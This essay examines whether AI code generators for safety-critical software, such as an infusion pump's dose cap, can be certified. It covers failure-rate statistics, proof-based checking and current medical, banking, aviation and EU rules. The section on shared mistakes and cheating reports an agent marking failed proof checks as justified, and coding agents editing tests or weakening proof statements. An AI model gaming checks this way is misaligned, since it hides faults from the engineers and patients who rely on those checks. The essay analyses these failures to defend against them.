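| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
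|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If n trials run without a failure, they support a failure rate below roughly 3/n, so supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. If one trial fails, the test can still support that rate, but it takes about 4,740 trials.

The 95% describes the test procedure, under which a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing. If a provider could take the test ten times with fresh trials and report only the best result, such a model would have a 40% chance of passing. The rules must therefore fix the number of attempts in advance.

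A small test set can support only a loose bound on the failure rate. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so even a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below 1.8%, at 95% confidence. In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's experiment, the model answered 33 tasks without error at one threshold, which supports an error rate below 8.7% at the same confidence. That bound is too optimistic, because they chose the threshold after seeing which answers were wrong.

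A bound on the failure rate also applies only to the mixture of cases that the evaluator tested. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports on a system that writes engineering models in a formal language and revises them until a checker accepts them. All 604 combinations of prompt and language model succeeded, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5% for that mixture of four language models. If each supplied a quarter of the cases, the bound for any one of them would be about 2%. The checker tests only whether the result follows the rules of the formal language, so it would accept a well-formed description of the wrong device.

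A test with no failures can't show that a model never fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound on a rare event's probability stays at zero until someone observes the event. Such a test is consistent both with a model that fails once in a million requests and with one that never fails.

### What counts as a trial

The calculation assumes that trials are independent and drawn from real use, and evaluations break this assumption more often than any other. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 rewordings for each of 100 tasks and the model passes all 3,000. If the model tends to get all the rewordings of a task right or all of them wrong, the evaluator has closer to 100 independent trials. Those support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 3%, compared with 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 independent trials. Running the same request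 3,000 times is even worse, because it measures the failure rate for that request alone.

Trials must also resemble the requests that engineers will send, which rules out public programming puzzles. A manufacturer could draw trials at random from its past requirements, though few firms have 2,995 that are unrelated. Even then, new projects will differ from old ones, and an attacker will choose requests that make the generator fail.

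The oracle also limits the result. If the tests catch only half of all faulty programs, 2,995 trials with no detected faults support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500. The true rate could be much higher if the tests cannot detect a common fault.

### Failures per request and failures per hour

A code-generating model's failure rate is measured in faulty programs per request, while a critical system's is usually measured in dangerous failures per hour of operation. Confusing the two can make a model look far safer than it is.

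Suppose a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 requests writes the code that caps a pump's dose, and a faulty version would allow a double dose about once in 10,000 hours of use. Multiplying the two rates gives an average of one failure in 10 million hours. But every pump of this design runs the same program, so there is a 99.9% chance that no pump ever fails this way and a 0.1% chance that every pump does, about once in 10,000 hours. In that second case, with 10,000 pumps in use, one of them would allow a double dose about once an hour.

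*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the traditional requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, a system would average about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

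Flight software may process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours. The allowed failure probability per input is then

10⁻⁹ / 360,000 ≈ 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵

Supporting this with 95% confidence would require running the finished program on about 10¹⁵ inputs without a failure. Requests to the model that wrote the program cannot replace these runs, however many are made.

Testing is more realistic for software that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls to 31.7 years if a system handles one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second. A thousand computers could run those tests in 12 days. A dose cap might be testable this way, since patients request doses at most a few times an hour, but the tests would have to cover realistic sequences of doses and check every answer.

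Voting among several versions of a program doesn't remove the problem. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But an evaluator would have to show that the failures are independent, which takes as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate directly. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 separately written versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

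Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer with no other evidence, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has the following chance of surviving another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. A 50% chance of running for a billion hours without a failure would require a billion failure-free hours first.

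Past success with a method also supports only modest claims. After n successes in n projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project succeeds. A model whose code had met its reliability target in ten pump projects would still have a 1 in 12 chance of missing it in the eleventh, assuming the projects are alike.

Regulators and standards writers know about these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* notes that bounds from testing are not low enough for aircraft electronics.

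In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument after two decades. They still held that some requirements exceed what anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service, but they denied having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, so the doubt shifts to whether the test oracle is correct. They also suggested treating good development practice as evidence that a program has no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. A model's failure rate per request can serve as evidence of this kind, because it helps estimate, before anyone checks a program, the chance that it is faultless.

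Stronger evidence has to come from the program itself. A proof that the dose cap never allows more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes would cover every dose history without any trials. As Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993, such a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the pump that may not match the real pump.

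## Checking each generated program instead of certifying the model

Suppose the pump's manufacturer verifies every generated program so thoroughly that no faulty one reaches a patient. If the model misinterpreted half its requests, engineers would lose time rejecting programs and asking again, but no patient would be harmed. On this view, a model's robustness affects the cost of software but not its safety, so nobody needs to certify the model.

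AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published in November 2026, promotes a product that "proves every line" of AI-written code. AdaCore sells verification tools, so it has an interest in recommending that each program be checked, but the argument is good. A check on the finished program can catch a fault regardless of its cause. A typo, an unlucky random sample or an attacker's hidden instruction can each lead to the clock-hour program, and a test with doses at 13:55 and 14:05 rejects it every time. A robustness certificate covers only the changes that an evaluator thought of. Aviation rules already exempt a tool from qualification if engineers verify its output.

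How far the argument holds depends on how many faulty programs the checks miss. Let q be the share of generated programs that are correct, and m the share of faulty programs that the checks accept. If engineers accept every correct program and request a new one after each rejection, then

share of released programs that are faulty = (1 − q)m / (q + (1 − q)m)

| Faulty programs the checks miss | Released programs that are faulty, if the model is right 90% of the time | The same, if it is right 45% of the time |
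|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.55% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011% | 0.012% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Unless the checks are perfect, the less accurate model remains about ten times as risky. But with very good checks, both risks may be small enough to ignore. "Verified well enough" therefore has to mean a very low m, and the usual checks differ greatly in how close they come to that.

| Check | Would it reject the clock-hour program? |
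|---|---|
| Human review | Only if the reviewer notices that the count resets on the hour |
| Tests | Only if a test gives doses on both sides of an hour boundary |
| Static analysis against a coding standard | No |
| Proof that the program never crashes | No |
| Proof against a full specification | Yes, if the specification limits the dose in any 60 minutes |

### Review, tests and static analysis

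Reviewers miss defects even when they read carefully. Seemann (2026) concludes in *Releasing AI-generated software* that demanding perfection from AI-written code would hold it to a standard human programmers have never met. This is a fair point against treating code reading as the gold standard, but whether a manufacturer can stop reading the code depends on how good its other checks are.

Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) showed this for security in *BaxBench*, a set of 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. They ran ordinary tests on each program and then attacked it with exploits written by experts. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, they could exploit about half of the programs that worked. Newer models probably do better, but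 a program with the same weaknesses would still pass ordinary tests.

Static analysis examines code without running it. The comparison of five chatbots on the MISRA C++ coding standard shows that a count of violations can reveal little. DeepSeek's code had the fewest violations, 13, but it didn't compile. ChatGPT's code had 18, and 12 of those came from a single line of example data. Only one was in the checksum functions, and ChatGPT fixed it when Umer pointed it out. The five programs broke 20 of the standard's 226 rules, most often by implicitly converting signed numbers to unsigned ones. Such conversions can cause real faults, so the check is worth running, even though the clock-hour program could comply with all 226 rules.

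Automated tools generally have trouble with faults of this kind because they look mainly for crashes and memory errors, and the clock-hour program gives the wrong dose without either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a program's unwritten rules. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. A model may therefore be a useful extra reviewer, but its failure to find a bug doesn't prove that the program is correct.

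### Formal proof

A proof can cover every input at once. The engineer writes a contract for each function, with a precondition that must be true when the function starts and a postcondition that must be true when it ends. The prover for SPARK, a language based on Ada, then tries to show that the function has no run-time errors, that it meets its postcondition whenever its precondition holds, and that every call to it satisfies the precondition (IEEE SecDev, *SPARK Tutorial Slides*, 2019). The prover turns each of these claims into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Loops usually need an extra hint called an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass.

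Dafny is another language with a built-in prover, and Verus adds one to Rust. Lean is a proof assistant, in which a person or a model writes the proof and a small program checks every step.

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, which treats code the same whether a human or an AI wrote it, is one of the few studies to report how long verification takes. It covers two modules from Scania trucks, both written by Scania's engineers. One warns the driver when steering fluid is low, and the other blocks the gearbox when the engine could overspeed. The toolchain compiles each module, tries to prove its contracts, checks it against MISRA C and checks how it interacts with other modules. The prover verified all 80 formulas for the steering module and all 86 for the gearbox module. The full set of checks took 41 and 87 seconds, respectively.

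Writing the specifications took far longer, about two person-weeks per module, including the time spent getting the proofs to succeed. The steering module has 88 lines of C and 271 lines of specifications. The researchers struggled with poor written requirements and resolved some ambiguities by reading the existing code, which a manufacturer can't do for a new product.

The same toolchain gave mixed results on AI-written versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a gearbox module that passed every check, including the MISRA check that Scania's version failed. (Scania allows some constructs that the standard rules forbid.) For the steering module, the prover ran out of time on every reported version from Sonnet and GPT-4o, which leaves open whether the code was correct. A manufacturer that relies on checking alone would have to reject such code, even if it is correct.

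Models have become much better at producing code that a prover accepts. In *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, Cramer and McIntyre (2025) were still exploring whether a language model could supply the annotations that SPARK needs. Later that year, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) introduced 12,504 specifications for testing "vericoding", which means generating code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Models available at the time succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These figures don't rank the languages, because the three sets contain different problems.

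By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). AdaCore reports that AI, without human guidance, wrote cryptographic code in SPARK from the US National Security Agency's formal specifications and fully proved it. AdaCore also reports that an agent working on a simulated rover proved on its own that the navigation software had no run-time errors, but only partly succeeded in proving that it behaved correctly. Most product software lacks the precise public specifications that cryptography has.

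A proof that a program has no run-time errors is valuable but limited. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the Anthropic proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries and inputs under 64 MB. They establish that, within a model of the processor and operating system, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Such a proof doesn't show that the program's output is correct, so the clock-hour program could have one and still double the dose.

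### A valid proof of an unsafe pump

A useful specification for the dose cap has to describe the doses themselves:

the pump gives a requested dose r if and only if r + Σ dᵢ ≤ 10 mg

The sum covers every dose dᵢ in the pump's log that the patient received less than 60 minutes ago. No one can prove that the clock-hour program meets this specification, because it doesn't. After 10 mg at 13:55, a request for 10 mg at 14:05 brings the total to 20 mg, so the pump must refuse it, but the program allows it. The specification uses "if and only if" because a program that refused every dose would satisfy "only if" alone.

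Suppose a model writes a program that meets the specification and a prover confirms it. The patient receives 10 mg at 13:55. At 14:00 a nurse changes the battery, which erases the dose log because the pump keeps it in temporary memory. At 14:05 the logged total is zero, so the pump gives another 10 mg. The patient has received a double dose, but the proof is still valid because the specification limits only logged doses. Daylight saving time could cause the same overdose. If the pump uses local time and the clock moves forward an hour, a dose from ten minutes ago appears to be 70 minutes old.

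More tests would not reveal either hazard, and neither would a robustness certificate for the model, because both would be based on the same specification. Engineers find such hazards by asking what happens when the power fails or the clock changes. They might then add a requirement to the specification that the log survive a battery change.

The specification becomes a weaker safeguard if a model writes it as well. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a tool that turned a false arithmetic claim into a provable theorem. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and proving it doesn't show that the original claim is correct. The paper also cites a study in which an agent got 89.5% of its Lean statements of graduate-level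 mathematics to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, on Verus, language models that judged AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the bad ones.

### Can checking keep up?

The practical objection is that models now write code much faster than people can read it. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner discloses in Bun's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the work used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

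Bun's port from Zig to Rust covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days, according to a Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026). Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent wrote code, two looked for errors and another applied the fixes. The port added more than a million lines. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, reading a million lines would take 5,000 hours, so finishing in 11 days would take about 57 reviewers working eight hours a day.

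Bun relied on its existing tests instead. The whole suite passed on six platforms before the team adopted the new code, with no tests removed or skipped. The team later found 19 regressions, which it says it has fixed. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported that Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked why anyone should trust these tests to check unreviewed code when they had missed so many bugs in the old version. Sumner's post lends this some support. Bun already ran a memory-error detector on every change and fed its functions random inputs around the clock, yet it still had a long list of memory bugs to fix.

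Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors, but about 4% of the new code is marked "unsafe", which turns off some of that protection.

The load continued after the port. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) counted 1,277 open change requests from Bun's coding bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) reports that by August the project had more than 5,000 open requests from all sources, and that the bot had made 15,800 changes in one month, compared with Sumner's 790. Lockwood and Piirainen are both critics of the project, and some open requests may be duplicates or abandoned. Bun still released the Rust version on 20 August, and *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that it passes 1,517 more compatibility tests than before.

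Bun is not safety-critical, and its example only partly applies to pump software. Bun had tests that people had written over years for the old program, while a new pump has none. But the most dangerous parts of a pump's software may be as small as Scania's 88-line module, and two weeks of specification work is practical for a module that size. A manufacturer can also generate less code. Slow review therefore delays the work, but it doesn't prove that checking everything is impossible. A manufacturer under pressure may still keep generating code at full speed and let the checks become a formality.

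### Shared mistakes and cheating

Checks are also weaker when a model tests its own code. If the model misinterprets "in an hour" as a clock hour in one request in ten and bases its tests on the same reading, the tests catch none of those errors. If a separate tester independently makes the same mistake one time in ten, only one program in a hundred has both the fault and tests that miss it. Real testers are not fully independent, since an ambiguous requirement misleads both people and models.

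AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes how an agent translated part of a US Air Force drone program from C++ to SPARK. The agent first wrote requirements and tests for the old program while reading its C++ code, and the tests exercised 98% of that code. It then wrote about a thousand lines of SPARK and compared the two programs' outputs. Where they differed, it usually changed the new program to match the old one.

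But when a camera wasn't pointing at the ground, the old program could wrongly calculate that the camera saw a strip of near-infinite or even negative width. The agent copied this fault, and the comparison could not expose it because both programs behaved the same way. The tests missed it despite their high coverage. AdaCore found the fault only when it tried and failed to prove a fairly narrow property of the new program, that it had no run-time errors.

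The case also shows how an agent can get around a prover. When its proofs failed, the agent filled the code with annotations that marked the failed checks as justified. A manufacturer that checked only that the report was clean might have accepted the code.

AdaCore says such shortcuts are not unusual when an agent struggles with a problem. Coding agents also sometimes edit the tests or write code that handles only the tested inputs. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has a similar incentive to weaken the statement it must prove instead of finding the bug. Cheating is worse than an ordinary error for anyone who relies on checks, because it raises m, the share of faulty programs that pass them.

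Manufacturers have three good defences, all of which limit what the code's author can influence.

Independent tests are the simplest check. People who have not seen the code, or at least a different model working from the approved requirement, write the tests, and the coding agent cannot read or edit them. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) describe a system that generates cruise-control software. They also advise telling the model that a test failed but not how, so that it fixes the program instead of fitting it to the test. This makes repairs slower because the model has less information.

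Engineers can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), but nobody has to read them because a program called Rocq checks each step. A model could cheat only by changing the statement it is proving, adding an unproved assumption or exploiting a bug in the checker. Engineers can guard against the first two by locking the specification and listing every assumption. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes proving properties of a complete Linux program in its compiled form, which also removes the need to trust the compiler.

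The protection is lost if the checker examines only a model's description of the code. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow in which a language model summarises a car's control code as a chain of events. Software then checks the chain against rules, such as one that forbids accelerating after the car detects a pedestrian. If the model leaves an event out of the summary, dangerous code can pass. A model may also write some of the rules.

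People must therefore be responsible for the specification. AdaCore argues that engineers who use SPARK need to review only the specification carefully and can skim the rest. This is reasonable for properties that the specification covers and the prover has confirmed. It also makes safety depend more heavily on the specification, because no second check would catch a hazard that the engineers leave out, such as the battery change. Seemann adds a legal reason for human responsibility, which is that a court can sentence the person who signed off the release but can't imprison a language model.

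### What is left of the case for certifying models

When people control a complete specification and an independent checker proves that the program meets it, a robustness certificate for the model adds almost nothing to safety. The proof holds however an engineer worded the request, and even if an attacker changed it on the way to the model. A buyer might still use robustness scores to choose a model that needs fewer attempts to produce a passing program, but that is a commercial decision and doesn't require an authorised body to certify the model.

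Few projects are in that position today. Where a manufacturer relies on review and tests, m is well above zero, and a less reliable model leaves more faults in the product. Evidence about the model is then relevant to safety, but a general robustness score is poor evidence. A more useful measure is the share of a model's programs that are faulty and still pass the manufacturer's checks, or (1 − q)m. A model that makes a few subtle errors could score worse than one that makes many obvious ones. To estimate this share, an evaluator could run the model on past requirements, apply the normal checks, and have specialists examine a sample of the accepted programs much more closely.

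The case for evaluating the model is strongest when its output becomes part of the checks. If a model turns the engineer's request into the formal specification, it can misread "in an hour" as a limit per clock hour, and the prover will then confirm a program that enforces the wrong limit. Robustness to wording matters for safety here because only a person who reads the specification can catch the mistake before it affects a patient. The same applies to a model that writes tests, extracts requirements or reviews code in place of a person. Evaluators have mostly measured the robustness of models that write programs, but for a manufacturer with a good prover, a model that writes specifications poses a greater risk.

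## What rules in healthcare, finance and infrastructure require now

Most of the main rules for medical devices, banks and aircraft apply to software regardless of who or what wrote it, and the company that sells or runs the software has to produce the evidence. The rules don't require a robustness test of a model whose code someone else fully verifies.

| Field | Do the texts address AI-written code? | Who produces the evidence? | Must anyone test the code-generating model for robustness? |
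|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Not code inside the device, though US guidance covers some AI tools used in factories and quality systems | The device manufacturer | No |
| US banks | Guidance on models excludes generative AI, while a framework for examiners covers its use in general | The bank | No |
| EU banks | No, but banks must review and test source code of any origin | The bank | No |
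| Aircraft | Policy papers discuss AI as a development tool | The company applying for approval | Not if someone verifies the code independently; otherwise the company must qualify the tool |
| Products sold in the EU | No, the law covers AI inside products and the security of the products themselves | The product manufacturer | No, unless the model is itself a high-risk AI system |

### Medical devices

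IEC 62304 is the international standard for medical device software. The 2006 text, as amended in 2015, has no separate rules for AI-written code. For a Class C function like the dose cap, the manufacturer must write requirements, produce a detailed design, verify each unit of code and test the assembled software. It must also check that the requirements are unambiguous, so a requirement that limits the dose "in an hour" should fail that check before the manufacturer gives it to a model.

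IEC 62304 covers development tools only lightly. The manufacturer must list in its development plan the tools it uses for Class C software. It must also control any tool or setting that could affect the software. For a code-generating model, that would mean recording at least the version, instructions and sampling settings. The standard has no equivalent of aviation's tool qualification levels, so it does not specify what evidence would justify trusting the model.

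A dose cap that a model wrote for this pump last week is not "software of unknown provenance", provided the manufacturer kept records. In the standard, that category covers ready-made software that nobody developed for the device, and older software without adequate development records. Some manufacturers may be tempted to use it for AI-written code anyway, but it would also fit poorly in practice, because one of its main safeguards is to check the published list of an item's known faults, and a new function has no such list.

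In the United States, the most recent relevant text is the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, issued on 3 February 2026. It covers software that a manufacturer uses to make devices or run its quality system. It expressly excludes software that is part of a device, such as the pump's code. For that software, the FDA refers manufacturers to its older guidance on software validation.

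Whether a coding tool falls under the 2026 guidance depends on what the code is for. If a model writes a script for the factory's test bench that passes or fails each finished pump based on its fluid delivery rate, the script is production software, so the manufacturer must validate it for its intended use. If nobody reviews the results, the FDA would generally consider the script a high process risk, meaning that a failure could foreseeably lead to an unsafe device.

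The model that wrote the script probably falls under the guidance too. The FDA includes development tools that test production software or automate its testing, and it mentions tools for developing scripts. It treats these tools as supporting software, which often carries less risk and needs less validation. The guidance also applies to AI tools used in production or the quality system, though it does not mention code generators by name.

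The rules are less clear for a model that writes the dose cap itself. The FDA's description of development tools mentions only those used for production and quality-system software. But since 2 February 2026, US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a quality standard that requires manufacturers to validate software used in their quality system. Product design is part of that system, so a cautious manufacturer would write down why the model is fit for its purpose. The explanation could be short if engineers verify every function independently.

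In one of the FDA's examples, which follows the same logic as tool qualification, a system automatically orders and delivers materials to a production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, a mix-up should not make the device unsafe, so the risk is not high. If the system also does the checking, the risk is high. By analogy, a model that writes code for engineers to check needs less scrutiny than one that also approves the code.

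The FDA also recommends considering reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones. A model could foreseeably misinterpret one wording of a request, so it would be sensible for a manufacturer to try several wordings when validating the tool. The guidance is not legally binding, so it cannot require this. Manufacturers are legally required to validate the software for its intended use, with effort in proportion to the risk.

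### Banks

A bank might ask a code generator for a program that lets a customer transfer at most $10,000 "in a day". If the program resets the total at midnight, a thief with a stolen password can take $10,000 at 23:55 and another $10,000 at 00:05. This is the same misreading as in the pump example, but the harm is financial.

US regulators issued new guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced SR 11-7, which banks had used since 2011.

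A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. Even without the footnote, a coding assistant would probably not qualify as a "model", which the guidance defines as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A coding assistant does estimate a probability for every token, but its output is code, and the bank uses that code rather than the probabilities.

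The guidance does not cover the assistant, but it may cover a program that the assistant writes. If the program estimates the chance that a borrower will default, it counts as a model, and the guidance applies just as it would if the bank's own staff had written it. The faulty transfer-limit program in this example falls outside the definition of a model because it follows fixed rules and estimates nothing.

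Each bank decides through its own risk management which controls suit anything outside the guidance's scope. The guidance is not enforceable even within its scope. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators have said they intend to look at generative AI separately. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin issued with the guidance, said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

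OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for the agency's examiners to use when evaluating how banks use AI, which the US administration now calls "super intelligence". It is mainly relevant to generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank gives the AI and how closely people supervise it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

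On that approach, a coding assistant whose work engineers review would rank below an agent that can change the live payment system. The framework's example uses include payments, fraud detection and operations, but not software development. The list is not exhaustive, so an examiner could still ask about coding tools. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no enforceable requirements. It suggests that a bank might document, before deployment and after a material change, what a system may do, and that the amount of testing may depend on the use.

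State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

The EU's rules for banks set stricter requirements for code. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their software. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) supplies the details. A provision reproduced in Advisera's *Article 16* requires firms to review source code using both static and dynamic testing, and to identify and analyse its vulnerabilities and anomalies. Internet-facing systems also need security testing.

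The same regulation requires the function that approves a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. A bank that let one agent write, test and approve the transfer-limit program would struggle to comply. As with the clock-hour program, even a compliant bank could miss the fault unless it ran a test with transfers both before and after midnight.

### Aircraft, railways and power

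Aviation regulators have written more about AI development tools than healthcare or banking regulators have, though mostly in plans and proposals. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, deals mainly with AI on board aircraft but also discusses AI as a tool for designing and checking them. The FAA acknowledges that it did not have AI in mind when it wrote its existing rules, but considers them general enough to apply. Companies remain responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

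The FAA sees some promise in using language models to develop software, test it and trace requirements. It suggests that trained models might eventually do this work with more assurance than people can, but warns that they can invent material or fail to follow a standard. The FAA ranks research on these uses second among its priorities for AI in the safety lifecycle, after the analysis of safety data.

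The roadmap contains no test that a code-generating model must pass. It scheduled a draft policy statement for late 2024, under which applicants would disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing documents, and discuss the route to certification with the FAA early. Disclosure would help FAA engineers decide where to look more closely, but applicants would still have to verify the code or qualify the tool.

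In Europe, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes in its announcement new guidance on further AI techniques and on advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's levels of AI depend on how the system works with its user, from supplying information to acting with little or no human intervention. These levels suit an AI system that assists a pilot better than a model that was used earlier to write the autopilot's code.

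In a paper presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) applies the existing principle of tool qualification to AI tools. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the level of qualification should match the risk. This would cover models that write tests or review code as well as those that write programs.

The EASA paper also lists robustness testing and configuration control among the evidence for AI-based systems. It doesn't explain how to test a language model that writes code, or what result would be good enough. An applicant who wanted to qualify one would have to agree on both with the regulator.

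Other infrastructure sectors have rules for tools and software changes, whatever their origin. Railway software in Europe falls under EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and uses tool classes T1 to T3, much like IEC 61508. For US nuclear plants, IEEE 7-4.3.2 has long let developers either show that a software tool works as required or use it in such a way that later verification catches the defects it misses. In North America, the grid security standard CIP-010 requires owners of the most critical control systems to test changes before using them. Because CIP-010 is a cybersecurity rule, a program that satisfies it could still open the wrong circuit breaker.

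### EU law across sectors

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general robustness requirement. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also resist manipulation, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Whether Article 15 covers a coding tool depends on the Act's definition of high risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its purpose, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or acting as a safety component in the electricity supply. A model that writes code for a hospital pump stays with the manufacturer or the model's provider, and the hospital receives an ordinary program. On a plain reading,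 the model is not a component of the pump, so Article 15 does not apply to it.

The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people. A model's mistake can certainly endanger people, but a tool that the product does not contain is hard to describe as a component. That would change if the model ran inside the pump, for example to rewrite the pump's software during use.

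Two other parts of the Act can apply to the model's provider. If the pump contained a high-risk AI system, suppliers of tools used in that system would have to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. A manufacturer might argue that this includes a coding tool, although the wording is unclear. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also carry out adversarial testing. Because this testing is meant to find and reduce large-scale risks to society, a model could pass without anyone checking how it interprets "in an hour".

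The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to AI used for listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The change would make little difference to a tool that is not high-risk. Aircraft follow a separate route, in which EASA adapts the Act's requirements to aviation law, and EASA published its proposal for doing so in November 2025.

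The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. A manufacturer must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test its security regularly and fix problems during a support period. The Act excludes medical devices, certified aviation products and most road vehicles, which have their own rules. It would cover a controller sold to a power company but not the pump.

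These duties cover the whole product, including any AI-written code in it. A component, in the definition reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, is software or hardware "intended for integration into an electronic information system". Generated code fits that definition once it is in the controller, but the model that wrote it does not. A coding tool sold as installable software is also a product, so its maker must secure it. That protects the developer's computer from attack but does not guarantee that the code the tool generates is correct.

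### A gap, or the right place for responsibility?

In banking, several people have treated the lack of a robustness requirement as an oversight. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance.

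A manufacturer may be responsible for a model's mistakes without having the information to predict them, which is a stronger argument for a gap in the rules than the absence of the word "AI". The Federal Reserve notes a similar problem in banking, where vendors may not share a model's code, data or methods, but it still expects banks to validate the models they buy. A large bank might negotiate for more information, but a small pump manufacturer has little leverage over a major AI company.

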